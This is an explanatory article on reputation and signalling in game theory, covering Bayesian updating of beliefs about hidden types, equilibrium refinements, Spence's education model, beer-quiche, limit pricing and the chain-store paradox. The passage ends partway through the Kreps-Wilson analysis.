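# Reputation building in games with a hidden type: how beliefs shape strategy

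## What is a reputation in game theory, and how do beliefs about it change?

In game theory, a player's reputation is what other players believe about some characteristic of that player that they cannot observe. For example, a lender cannot see whether a borrower is honest, and a firm considering entering a market cannot see whether the firm already there would rather lose money than share the market. The lender and the entrant have to judge from past conduct. Knowing this, the borrower and the established firm may act partly to influence those judgments. In the theory of reputation, each side reasons this way about the other. The theory is used to work out when a player gains by building up a favourable belief, how long the belief lasts, and when the effort is wasted or does harm. Its founding papers date from 1982 and use a method for modelling hidden information that was developed in the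 1960s.

### Repeated games and hidden types

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a sequential game, the players take turns and observe at least some of the earlier moves. Reputation depends on a sequence of moves because it links earlier moves to expectations about later ones. Most models create this sequence by repeating a single encounter, called the stage game, many times.

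*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses a simple stage game throughout, in which a firm chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first.

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm exerts high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm exerts low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

High effort lowers the firm's payoff by 1 whatever the customer buys. The customer does better with the expensive product only if the chance of high effort is above one half. If the two meet once and choose simultaneously, the firm shirks, the customer foresees this and buys the cheap product, and each gets 1, though both would prefer the top-left cell. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

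Now suppose the same firm faces a new customer every period, and each customer knows what the firm did before. The firm is a long-run player, and the customers are short-run players, who care only about their own purchase. The firm discounts future payoffs by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 1 received t periods from now is worth δᵗ today. A patient player has δ near 1. At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten periods away is worth about 35% as much as the same payoff today. Economists usually multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ, so that a steady payoff of 2 per period is worth exactly 2 and totals stay comparable with the numbers in the table.

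The games so far have complete information, meaning that every player knows everyone's payoffs. Theorists struggled for a long time to analyze games without it. Suppose two competing firms don't know each other's costs. Each must guess the other's costs, then what the other guesses about its own costs, then what the other thinks about that guess, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way around this regress. In his reformulation, the game begins with a chance move that draws a type for each player from a probability distribution all the players know. A type is a full description of a player's private characteristics, and each player learns only its own. The players then know all the rules, including the distribution, and lack only the full result of an early chance move, a kind of ignorance that game theorists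 already knew how to handle.

Harsanyi also pictured the lottery as a random draw of the players from populations that contain a mix of types. This suits reputation well, because a customer who walks into an unfamiliar shop can treat it as one drawn from a population in which, say, one in a hundred shops would never cheat. The customer's prior, or starting belief, is then a one in a hundred chance that this shop would never cheat.

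The method requires the players to agree on the odds of the lottery. Harsanyi assumed this agreement and separately considered games in which the players' probabilities cannot all come from one distribution. Reputation models generally stipulate a shared prior.

Reputation models tend to use very few types. The normal type has the payoffs in the table and maximises them over the whole game. A commitment type follows one fixed rule, such as high effort in every period, regardless of what happens. Mailath gives the example of a firm whose technology guarantees high effort. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, note that a commitment type can also be an ordinary maximiser with odd tastes, who earns 1 in each period it takes its favourite action and 0 otherwise. These tastes must be strong enough to make taking that action in every period the best policy over the whole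 repeated game. Preferring the action within a single period is not enough, because the player might still choose a different one to influence later play.

### Two meanings of reputation

The audience is the set of players who do not know a player's type. That player's reputation, written μ, is the probability the audience currently assigns to the player being the commitment type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, likewise defines reputation as the opponents' belief about the long-run player's type after a given history.

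Economists also use the word "reputation" more loosely, for games with no hidden type. Suppose customers buy the expensive product as long as the firm has never shirked, and the cheap one forever after it shirks. A firm that shirks earns 3 in that period and 1 in every later period, for an average discounted payoff of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. Continued high effort gives an average of 2. The firm therefore keeps up its effort whenever δ is at least one half, and it is natural to say the firm is protecting a reputation for quality that one lapse would destroy.

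Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach, because the word "reputation" is only an interpretation of an equilibrium and adds nothing to the analysis. The customers have learned nothing about the firm, since they knew its payoffs from the start. After a hundred periods of high effort, the remaining game is identical to the game on the first day, and customers have no reason to expect high effort except that this particular equilibrium prescribes it. With the same payoffs and patience, there is another equilibrium in which the firm always shirks and every customer buys the cheap product. Mailath reports that when δ is at least one half, every payoff to the firm between 1 and 2 arises in some equilibrium.

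The approach that Mailath and Samuelson call adverse selection, economists' term for problems that arise from one side's hidden characteristics, starts from the type lottery instead. Customers might believe there is a 1% chance that the firm is a committed type, which always exerts high effort. If they expect the normal firm always to shirk, as in the earlier equilibrium, a single period of high effort convinces them that the firm is the committed type. The normal firm can therefore give up 1 today, be taken for the committed type tomorrow, and earn at least 2 in every period after that. A reasonably patient firm would do this, so permanent shirking is no longer an equilibrium.

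The model now explains more, because it contains a reason for past behaviour to change expectations. But this depends on assuming that an additional type exists, and the type has to be of the right kind. For example, Mailath observes that a small chance that the firm is committed to low effort leaves the set of Nash equilibria of the repeated game largely unchanged.

### Updating a reputation

How far should one action move μ? Consider a supplier who makes a promise every month. The commitment type always keeps its promises. The normal type keeps each one with probability q. An audience with reputation μ in mind expects the next promise to be kept with probability

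μ + (1 − μ)q,

because the supplier may be committed, or may be normal and keep its word this time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives the reputation after a kept promise as

new μ = μ / [μ + (1 − μ)q].

Wolitzky writes the new reputation as the old one divided by the probability the audience had assigned to the action it then saw. A surprising good deed therefore raises a reputation a great deal, and an expected one hardly raises it at all.

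The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds that the supplier is committed are μ/(1 − μ), and a kept promise multiplies them by the ratio of how likely each type was to keep it:

new odds = old odds × (1/q).

Suppose the prior is 1% and the normal type keeps half its promises. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double each time the player keeps a promise.

| Promises kept so far | Odds of commitment type | Reputation μ | Chance the next promise is kept |
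|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7.5% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24.4% | 62.2% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56.4% | 78.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91.2% | 95.6% |

After seven kept promises, the audience thinks the supplier is more likely than not to be the commitment type, which never breaks a promise. One broken promise at any point therefore reduces the probability of that type to zero. Keeping later promises cannot raise it again, because each kept promise doubles the odds, and doubling zero gives zero. A prior of exactly zero cannot rise either, so the results require the audience to give the commitment type some positive probability, however small.

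The size of the prior has a modest effect on how many kept promises the supplier needs. With a prior of one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, it needs ten instead of seven to raise the belief above one half. How often the normal type keeps its promises matters much more. If it keeps 90% of them, it is hard to tell from a type that always keeps them. Each kept promise then multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and getting from 1% to above one half takes 44 of them.

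Bayes' rule implies that the audience expects its belief, μ, to stay the same on average. At the start of the example, it sees a 50.5% chance that μ will rise to 1.98% and a 49.5% chance that μ will fall to zero, which average to the 1% it began with. But if a normal supplier privately decides to keep every promise while the audience still believes it keeps half, that supplier can expect μ to rise every month.

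### Why beliefs and strategies need solving together

The example took q = 1/2 as given, but the normal type chooses q. If each kept promise doubles the odds and a good reputation brings in business, the normal supplier may want to keep every promise, and an audience that understands the supplier's incentives will expect this.

If we change only that assumption and set q = 1, the normal type always keeps its promises in order to look good. The multiplier 1/q is now 1, so μ is still 1% after seven kept promises, or seven hundred. The audience sees the same conduct as before but learns nothing from it, because both types now behave the same way.

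The audience still expects the supplier to keep its next promise with certainty, since both types would keep it, even though it thinks the supplier is 99% likely to be normal. Strictly speaking, a reputation is a belief about type, but customers act on a belief about behaviour, μ + (1 − μ)q, which depends only partly on their belief about type. Wolitzky makes a related point about the general theory. A player who always takes the same action may convince others only that it will keep taking that action, not that it is committed to it, and this is enough for the player's payoff.

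What an action reveals depends on how the audience expects each type to behave, and how the normal type wants to behave depends on what the audience will conclude. With q = 1, a kept promise no longer raises μ, though a broken one could still ruin it. Whether that risk is enough to keep the normal type at q = 1 depends on its payoffs and patience. In a separating equilibrium the types act differently, in a pooling equilibrium they act alike, and in a semi-separating equilibrium the normal type imitates the other only some of the time. The normal type is willing to mix in this way only if q is at a level that leaves it indifferent between keeping its word and breaking it. Beliefs and strategies therefore have to be worked out together. Rasmusen (2005) notes in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* that strategies alone no longer define an equilibrium, and that the definition needs a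 set of strategies together with a set of beliefs.

### Equilibrium, and beliefs after a surprise

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is too permissive for games played over time. It can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out, as long as the threat deters everyone from testing it. The usual fix is subgame perfection, which requires sensible play in every self-contained part of the game. It fails here because a part of the game that begins after the type lottery is not self-contained, since the audience does not know the lottery's outcome. Manea, in *Game Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that the only proper subgame left is the whole game, so the requirement has no effect until someone specifies what the audience believes at each point.

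Two closely related definitions do this. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal from every point in the game onward, given the player's beliefs at that point and the other players' strategies. Those beliefs follow from the prior and the equilibrium strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Kreps and Wilson (1982) had earlier proposed a stricter definition, sequential equilibrium, in *Sequential Equilibria*, which also restricts beliefs where Bayes' rule does not apply.

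Such places exist in almost every reputation model. If the supplier with q = 1 breaks a promise, Bayes' rule cannot determine the audience's new belief. Both types were certain to keep the promise, so breaking it had probability zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. A belief that follows an action that should never occur in the equilibrium is called an off-path belief. It must still be specified, because the normal type keeps its promises on account of what the audience would think if it broke one.

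If the commitment type is a mechanical rule that never breaks a promise, a supplier that breaks one must be normal. But if the commitment type is a maximiser with unusual tastes, it could break a promise by mistake, so the supplier could still be either type. The tough type in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) is a maximiser of this sort, so they have to assume that a lapse reveals the weak type. In their model, the chain-store game, an established firm faces a line of would-be rivals, who treat any failure to fight as proof of weakness and never change their minds afterwards. Kreps and Wilson call this choice of beliefs "somewhat arbitrary", since other beliefs would support the same behaviour. Some beliefs would not, because if a lapse left the firm's reputation high enough, the weak type would prefer to lapse and the behaviour would no longer be an equilibrium.

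Off-path beliefs can even decide the outcome of the game, as one of Rasmusen's examples shows. A firm considering entry is strong or weak with equal probability and knows which. The incumbent does not know, and earns 50 from sharing the market, 60 from fighting a weak entrant and 0 from fighting a strong one. In one equilibrium, both types enter. The incumbent learns nothing from entry, expects 30 from a fight, and shares. In another, neither type enters because the incumbent would fight. It believes that any entrant would be strong with probability only 0.1, so it would expect 54 from a fight. It would also fight at any other probability below one in six. Bayes' rule allows this belief because entry never happens in that equilibrium, but it is hard to see why weak firms would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.

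The extra condition in sequential equilibrium restricts what players can believe after an unexpected move. It starts from strategies in which every player, at every move, takes each available action with at least some tiny probability. Nothing then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule applies everywhere. The tiny probabilities then shrink to zero. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, summarise the definition as requiring that beliefs on the equilibrium path come from Bayes' rule and that beliefs off it are limits of the beliefs that go with such fully mixed strategies.

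Sequential equilibrium rules out less than it seems to, because its definition does not restrict which type makes mistakes more often. In the entry example, suppose strong firms enter by mistake with probability ε and weak firms with probability 9ε. Bayes' rule then gives a 0.1 chance that an entrant is strong, however small ε becomes. The odd belief therefore survives in the limit, and the equilibrium without entry is also sequential.

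It does exclude a player revealing something that the player does not know. In an example from *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025), a sender with no private information about an unknown fact chooses a test of it, and a receiver sees the choice of test and the result. If beliefs only have to follow Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path, the receiver may respond to an unexpected choice of test by becoming certain that the fact is unfavourable, even when the result is good. Sequential equilibrium rules this out in the finite version of the game. Watson complains that applied papers often say they use Bayes' rule "where applicable" without stating which further restrictions they impose, and in a case like this one the prediction depends on those restrictions.

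Watson points to a 1991 definition by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole that spells out the restrictions for the simpler games that most reputation models use. Beliefs about a player's type may respond only to that player's own actions. Updating also resumes after a surprise. If an unexpected act leaves the audience with a belief of 30%, the audience updates from 30% by Bayes' rule after the next act, provided the rule applies to that act.

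Even so, an audience can interpret a surprise perversely. In a two-round version of their game with a prior of two thirds on the tough type, Kreps and Wilson describe a sequential equilibrium in which even the tough firm gives way in the first round, because a rival who saw it fight would lower the probability that it is tough to one quarter. They reject this equilibrium as not very sensible and add the condition that replacing some of a firm's concessions with fights must never make it look less tough. With that condition, the play that occurs in equilibrium is unique except at a few isolated values of the prior.

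## When does one costly action reveal a player's type?

The audience in the earlier example learned from kept promises only because the two types kept them at different rates. But an opportunistic supplier wants a good name as much as an honest one does. If keeping promises costs little, both will keep them and the audience will learn nothing. The opportunistic supplier stops imitating the honest one when imitation costs it more than the good name is worth. Signalling games, in which the informed player acts only once, are the simplest setting for working out when that happens.

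### How a signalling game works

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) describes a standard form of signalling game with two players, a sender and a receiver. Harsanyi's lottery draws the sender's type, and the sender then chooses an action, called the signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, updates its belief about the type, and responds. The game then ends, and each player's payoff can depend on the type, the signal and the response.

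In one example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is a good car or a lemon, and the buyer does not. Praising the car achieves nothing, because the owner of a lemon would praise it too. But the owner can offer to pay for repairs for up to four months, which costs more if the car is about to break down.

If only the owners of good cars offer the warranty, the equilibrium is separating and the buyer learns the car's type. If all owners make the same offer, the equilibrium is pooling and the buyer's belief stays at the prior. In a semi-separating equilibrium, every owner of a good car and a third of the owners of lemons might offer the warranty, so an offer makes the buyer more confident that the car is good, but not certain.

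Separation usually depends on a condition that economists call single-crossing. If one type is willing to send a costlier signal in return for a better response, every higher type must strictly prefer to do so. Roughly, the signal must cost the low type more than the high type.

### Spence's education example

The classic example is from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Before hiring, an employer cannot tell low-ability workers, who will produce 1, from high-ability workers, who will produce 2, and it pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce. Schooling does not raise productivity in this example. An amount y of schooling costs a low-ability worker y and a high-ability worker y/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

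Let G be how much more the employer pays a worker it believes is able. With Spence's numbers, G is 1. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y of schooling is able and that everyone else is not. Each worker then gets either no schooling or exactly y, since no other amount raises the wage further. Getting y of schooling gives the low type a net gain of G − y and the high type a net gain of G − y/2. The low type gets no schooling if y is at least G, and the high type gets y if y is at most 2G, so the types separate when y lies between G and 2G.

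| Schooling required (G = 1) | Low type's gain | High type's gain | Who gets schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Both |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | High type only |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | Neither |

If G rises to 2, a requirement of 1.5 no longer separates the types, because low-ability workers gain more from the raise than they lose by meeting the requirement. The requirement has to rise to at least 2, and more generally it has to rise with the value of a good reputation.

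If the schooling requirement is outside the range, the employer's experience contradicts its belief. When half the workers are able and the requirement is 0.5, the employer pays 2 to workers who turn out to produce 1.5 on average. If the requirement is 2.5, nobody gets schooling, and the workers the employer expected to produce 1 also average 1.5. Spence defines an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that the resulting data do not contradict, so neither case is an equilibrium.

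Other beliefs support pooling. If the employer draws no conclusion from a lack of schooling, it pays everyone 1.5, and nobody gets any schooling as long as it would take more than 1 unit to look able. Or the employer may assume that anyone below some level, say 0.4, is a low type. Both types then get 0.4 units to avoid a wage of 1, and the employer still pays 1.5. Meeting this requirement conveys no information about type, and because everyone meets it, the employer never sees a worker who could disprove its assumption. This kind of pooling can occur even if schooling is equally difficult for both types.

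In this model, an action can separate the types only if it costs them different amounts, but that difference is not enough. Spence supposes that schooling comes only in blocks of 1 or 3 units. Three units are not worthwhile even for the high type, who would bear a cost of 1.5 for a raise of 1. One unit fails to separate the types because the low type does just as well by copying the high type as by getting no schooling.

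With more than two types, each type above the lowest must choose a signal that the type below would not copy. In *Lecture 3*, a set of MIT slides, Wolitzky (2024) uses a version in which a worker of ability θ bears a cost of y/θ for y units of schooling. With abilities of 1, 2 and 3, the lowest type gets no schooling, the middle type needs 1 unit, and the top type needs 3, because the middle type would copy anything less. These are the lowest levels of schooling that separate the three types.

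Separation can leave every worker worse off. When half the workers are able and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. In a separating equilibrium, the low type earns 1 and the high type keeps 2 − y/2, which is below 1.5 whenever the requirement y exceeds 1. Able workers can gain from separation only if they are a minority, because the average wage they would earn without signaling is then low.

The employer's beliefs can also lead it to treat identical groups differently. In Spence's example, men and women have the same abilities and the same schooling costs, but the employer requires 1.1 units of schooling from men and 1.9 from women for the same wage. Both figures lie between 1 and 2, so both beliefs match what the employer observes. Able women therefore bear a schooling cost of 0.95, compared with 0.55 for able men, and an outsider might wrongly attribute the difference to the women themselves.

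### Beer, quiche and the intuitive criterion

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 works in Spence's example because the equilibrium doesn't restrict what the employer believes about education levels that no worker chooses. If the requirement is 1.8, the employer can assume that a worker with 1.2 units has low ability and pay the low wage. But that belief makes little sense, because a low-ability worker would never spend 1.2 to gain 1.

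In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed restrictions on such beliefs. In their best-known example, player A is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%. Surly types prefer beer for breakfast and wimps prefer quiche. Player B watches A eat and then decides whether to challenge A to a duel. A gets 1 for eating the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding the duel. B gets 1 for fighting a wimp or leaving a surly type alone.

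| A's type | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly (90%) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp (10%) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

B fights only if the chance of facing a wimp is above one half. The types cannot separate, because if only wimps ate quiche, B would fight anyone who ate it. A wimp would then get 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, and would switch to beer. A wimp loses 1 by drinking beer but gains 2 by escaping the duel, so the loss is too small to keep wimps from drinking it, as with schooling below G.

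There are two pooling equilibria. In one, both types drink beer and B does not fight, because the chance of a wimp is still 10%. B would fight anyone who ate quiche. In the other, both types eat quiche and B would fight anyone who drank beer. Surly types eat quiche because it gives them a payoff of 2, while beer and a duel would give them 1. This second equilibrium requires B to conclude that an unexpected beer drinker is probably a wimp.

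The intuitive criterion rules out that conclusion. It requires the receiver to give zero probability to any type that could not gain from the unexpected signal, compared with its equilibrium payoff, even if the signal brought the best response that type could plausibly hope for. If some type would then gain by sending the signal, the equilibrium fails. In the quiche equilibrium, a wimp already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while a surly type gets 2 and could get 3. B should therefore infer that a beer drinker is surly and not fight, which would lead surly types to switch to beer. The beer equilibrium passes because only a wimp could gain from switching to quiche, so B is right to fight anyone who does.

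With two types, the criterion also leaves only one of Spence's equilibria. A low type would never get more than 1 unit of schooling, so the employer must treat anyone with more than 1 unit as able, and able workers have no reason to get more than that. It rules out pooling as well. If everyone earns 1.5 without schooling, a low type would not get 0.6 units even for a wage of 2, but a high type would gain by doing so, ending up with 1.7 after the cost of schooling. The only remaining equilibrium is separation at the minimum, y = G.

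With three or more types, the argument fails. Wolitzky explains that to rule out the lowest type, a signal must be unattractive to that type even if it brings the top wage, but a middle type that sends it can count on no more than a middle wage. A stricter condition, D1, which grew out of work by Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, restores the result. Under D1, the receiver rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the signal under every response that would make the first type willing to send it.

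### How much do these arguments assume?

The intuitive criterion treats an unexpected action as a deliberate attempt to do better, but there are other ways to interpret it. Rasmusen shows how much the interpretation matters with an example of admissions to an economics PhD program. Nine in ten potential applicants hate economics. A rejected applicant loses 1. If the university admits someone who hates economics, both the university and the student lose 10, and if it admits someone who loves it, both gain 20. In one equilibrium, nobody applies because the university would reject anyone who did.

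Suppose someone applies even though the university is certain to reject them. If the university thinks the application is a mistake that either type could make, the chance that the applicant is a hater is still 90%, so it should reject them. Under the intuitive criterion, the applicant must love economics, because a hater loses from applying whatever the university does. The university should then admit the applicant, so the equilibrium no longer holds. But the university might also conclude that anyone foolish enough to apply is unlikely to love economics.

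Cho and Kreps defended their reading by imagining a speech in which the surly type, drinking beer, points out that a wimp would have no reason to do the same. Wolitzky cites the Stiglitz critique, which is that if players can make such speeches, the model should include the speeches and the conclusions listeners draw from them. Kreps and Sobel report a related complaint that the criterion compares each deviation with the payoffs of the equilibrium under test, even though players can't count on those payoffs if that equilibrium is suspect.

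The criterion matters a good deal when low types are rare. Suppose only 1% of Spence's workers have low ability. If no one gets schooling, everyone earns 1.99. The criterion rejects this outcome because an able worker could get 0.012 units of schooling, which a low type would not do even for a wage of 2, and end up with 1.994 after the cost of schooling. But if all the able workers did this, the wage for workers without schooling would drop to 1, and low types would copy them. Separation would then take a full unit of schooling, leaving able workers with only 1.5. As Kreps and Sobel put it for cars, a single lemon forces the owner of every good car to offer a long warranty. They call this perhaps the least appealing part of the theory.

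The main reply is that the same equilibria can be rejected without relying on imagined speeches, because they are also not strategically stable. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had defined a strategically stable outcome as, roughly, one that survives every small disturbance to the players' strategies. In games with finitely many types, signals and responses, and leaving aside coincidences in the payoffs, an equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion is not stable in this sense.

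Other replies remove the surprise altogether. Wolitzky describes models in which inexperienced senders try every signal while they learn, so receivers learn from experience which types send which signals. One such model, by Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg, leads to a condition even stricter than the intuitive criterion. In another approach, by Tommaso Denti, B has to pay a little to see what A chooses. If everyone ate quiche, B would learn nothing by looking and so wouldn't pay. Surly types could then drink beer safely, and they would. As the cost of looking shrinks to zero, wimps almost always drink beer too, the outcome Cho and Kreps favoured.

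The case against the quiche equilibrium is strong because quite different arguments lead to the same conclusion. The case against pooling when low types are rare is weaker. George Mailath and colleagues proposed in 1993 that the receiver should, where possible, interpret an unexpected action as an attempt to move to another equilibrium that the sender prefers. In the example with 1% low types, that rule selects pooling.

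### Limit pricing

An established firm sometimes charges less than its most profitable price, apparently to keep rivals out. A rival has no obvious reason to care about today's price, since the firm can change it after the rival enters. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1982 that the price matters because it can signal the firm's costs. *Advertising and limit pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1988) extends their model.

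Suppose a monopolist sells 10 − P units at price P, and its cost per unit is either 2 or 4. With no threat of entry, the low-cost firm would charge 6 and earn 16, and the high-cost firm would charge 7 and earn 9. A potential rival sees the price but not the cost, and would make money by entering only against a high-cost firm. Keeping the rival out is worth 4 to either type.

If the low-cost firm charges 6, the high-cost firm will copy it, since it would still earn 8 and so give up 1 to gain 4. At a price of 5, the high-cost firm would earn 5 and give up as much as it stood to gain, so it has no reason to copy. The low-cost firm earns 15 at that price and gives up only 1. It loses less from the price cut because its extra units cost less to make.

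Any price from 4 to 5 can separate the types if the rival would enter after seeing any other price. But the high-cost firm could never gain by charging less than 5, and once the rival recognises this, 5 is the only separating price left. Bagwell and Ramey prove that, in general, at most one separating equilibrium survives this test. When the low-cost firm's ordinary price would not deter copying, the firm charges what an unthreatened monopolist with even lower costs would charge. In this example, 5 is the price a firm with no costs would choose. Bagwell and Ramey also let the firm signal by advertising, and find that it spends nothing on advertising that does not attract customers.

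In the separating equilibrium, the low price deters no profitable entry. The rival enters against high-cost firms and stays out against low-cost ones, just as it would if it knew their costs, and the low-cost firm's customers pay 5 instead of 6. Only pooling can deter profitable entry, because the high-cost firm then copies the low-cost one and the rival stays out if its prior leads it to expect a loss. The intuitive criterion does not remove all of these pooling equilibria. For instance, if both types charge 6, the low-cost firm already has its most profitable price and no rival, so it gains nothing by revealing its type. In Spence's model, by contrast, an able worker can always gain by raising the employer's belief in their ability until the employer is certain of it.

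### Can players learn to signal?

So far each player has known the other's strategy. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (November 2026), Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler asked whether simple learning algorithms reach an equilibrium without starting from that knowledge. In a first-order method, each player repeatedly shifts some probability towards the actions that would give a higher payoff against the opponent's current strategy. Signalling games complicate this because the receiver's best response depends on its belief, which changes whenever the sender's strategy does.

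An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by changing any part of its strategy. For equilibria in which every signal is used, Sahitaj and colleagues proved that payoffs pull nearby strategies back towards the equilibrium if and only if it is strict. Two standard methods therefore converge to a strict equilibrium of this kind if they start close enough to it. The conditions that usually guarantee convergence from any starting point can fail even with two types, two signals and two responses.

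They then ran four methods on seven families of two-type games, each 50 times from starting points near an equilibrium and 50 times from random ones. In five of the families, including one modelled on Spence's, all but one of the runs converged. When a game had several equilibria, the starting point determined which one the players reached.

In another reputation game, an established firm has probability μ = 0.4 of being committed to fighting and is otherwise normal. The firm fights or accommodates a rival, which then stays or leaves. The normal firm gets 2 if it accommodates and the rival stays, 1 if it fights and the rival stays, and 4 if it fights and the rival leaves. The rival gets 1 from staying against a normal firm, −1 from staying against a committed one, and 0 from leaving.

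If the normal firm always fought, a fight would leave μ at 0.4 and the rival would stay, so fighting would not pay. If it never fought, a fight would prove commitment and the rival would leave, so fighting would pay very well. The only equilibrium is semi-separating. The normal firm fights with probability 2/3, which raises μ after a fight to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 1/2

and leaves the rival indifferent. The rival stays after a fight with probability 2/3, which gives the normal firm an average of 2 from fighting, the same as from accommodating.

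Three of the four methods never reached this equilibrium, and their strategies were still changing when the runs ended. This is probably because indifferent players have no incentive to keep to their equilibrium strategies. When the firm fights too often, the rival learns to stay, the firm then learns to fight less, and its fights become convincing again. The fourth method, called "optimistic", takes an extra step on the assumption that the next round's payoffs will resemble the last. It converged in all 50 runs from both kinds of starting point, typically within 40 to 70 rounds. In a larger version with three committed types, it was again the only method to converge, but it often needed thousands of rounds, and 18% of its runs from random starting points failed.

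These results suggest that a semi-separating equilibrium, which is central to the best-known models of reputation, is harder to reach by gradual adjustment than a strict one. They apply to particular algorithms with fixed step sizes and do not show how people would behave.

### What a single signal leaves out

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his analysis. He argued that job seekers enter the market too rarely to "invest in acquiring signaling reputations". Their signals are credible because they are costly, whereas more prominent players can rely on a reputation for reliability. A worker pays for schooling once, the employer responds once, and the resulting belief is not used again.

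A player who stays in the game can benefit more than once from the belief that a costly action creates. Suppose a low-ability worker needs schooling that costs 1.5 to look able. A single raise of 1 would not justify the schooling, but if a second employer also saw only the schooling, the worker would get raises worth 2 in total, and imitation would become worthwhile. A signal that separates the types in a single encounter may therefore fail to do so when the encounter repeats. Repetition also lets a player build the belief gradually, making a small sacrifice each time and watching how the audience responds, and later give up the reputation for a one-time gain.

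## How can a small chance of toughness deter rivals for many rounds?

If a firm that operates in many markets cuts its prices sharply when a rival enters one of them, firms thinking of entering the others may notice and stay away. Kreps and Wilson open their paper with the economist F. M. Scherer's description of this demonstration effect. Many economists doubted that it could work. As Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explain in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, they argued that predatory pricing is expensive, that it rarely drives out a rival who knows the low prices are temporary, and that new rivals will arrive once prices go back up.

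### Selten's paradox

Selten (1974) modeled the dispute as a game in *The chain store paradox*. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential rival. The rivals decide one after another whether to enter, and each has seen everything that happened before. When a rival enters, the chain either accommodates it by sharing the market or fights it with a price war. The chain wants to maximize its total profit over all 20 towns.

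The table shows Selten's payoffs, as reported in Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), and Kreps and Wilson's general version, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

| Outcome in one town | Rival (Selten) | Chain (Selten) | Rival (general) | Chain (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 | 0 | a |
| Rival enters, chain accommodates | 2 | 2 | b | 0 |
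| Rival enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 | b − 1 | −1 |

Selten's game is the case a = 1.5 and b = 1/2. Subtracting 2 from each of the chain's payoffs and halving the result turns 5, 2 and 0 into 1.5, 0 and −1 without changing its incentives. Subtracting 1 and halving converts the rivals' payoffs in the same way.

The game can be solved by working backward from the last town. No later rival is watching there, so the chain would accommodate an entrant, and the last rival therefore enters. In the second-to-last town, the chain knows that the last rival will enter whatever happens. Fighting would lower its payoff and deter nobody, so it accommodates again, and the second-to-last rival enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40 in Selten's payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts point out that past fights make no difference to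 this argument. Even a rival who had seen the chain fight every previous entrant would expect it to accommodate the next one.

That is hard to believe. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines that the first seven rivals enter and the chain fights them all, earning nothing. The eighth rival can enter on the same reasoning that proved wrong for the first seven, or it can stay out. If it and the next eight rivals stay out, the chain earns 45 from those nine towns, more than it would have earned by accommodating every rival.

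Selten accepted the induction as logically inescapable, but wrote that in the chain's position "I would follow the deterrence theory" (the passage appears in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory*, 2013). He called the conflict a paradox because seeing the logic did not make deterrence less plausible. According to Trockel, he concluded that game theory should stop assuming unlimited rationality.

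One way to stop the induction is to remove the last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the line of rivals never ends and the chain is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the chain would fight anyone who entered, so nobody enters. But there is another in which everyone enters and the chain never fights, and there are uncountably many more, so the model predicts very little. The founding papers of 1982 instead kept the last town and the rational players, and changed what the rivals know.

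### Adding a small doubt

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the incumbent is tough with a small probability μ and otherwise weak. The weak incumbent has the payoffs in the table. The tough one gets 0 from fighting and −1 from accommodating, perhaps because its costs are low or it enjoys a fight, so it fights every entrant. The rivals have the same payoffs as before and see all past moves, but not the incumbent's type.

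A rival that expects a fight with probability p gets b − p on average from entering. It therefore enters if p is below b, stays out if p is above b, and is indifferent if they are equal.

With one round left, a weak incumbent would accommodate, so the chance of a fight is μ. The last rival stays out if μ is above b.

Suppose two rounds are left and a rival has entered. If μ is above b, a weak incumbent fights. The rivals expect both types to fight, so fighting doesn't change μ, and the last rival stays out. The incumbent loses 1 in this round and gains a in the next.

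If μ is below b, the weak incumbent must fight only some of the time, as in the earlier semi-separating example. If it always fought, a fight would not deter the last rival. If it never fought, a fight would certainly deter that rival.

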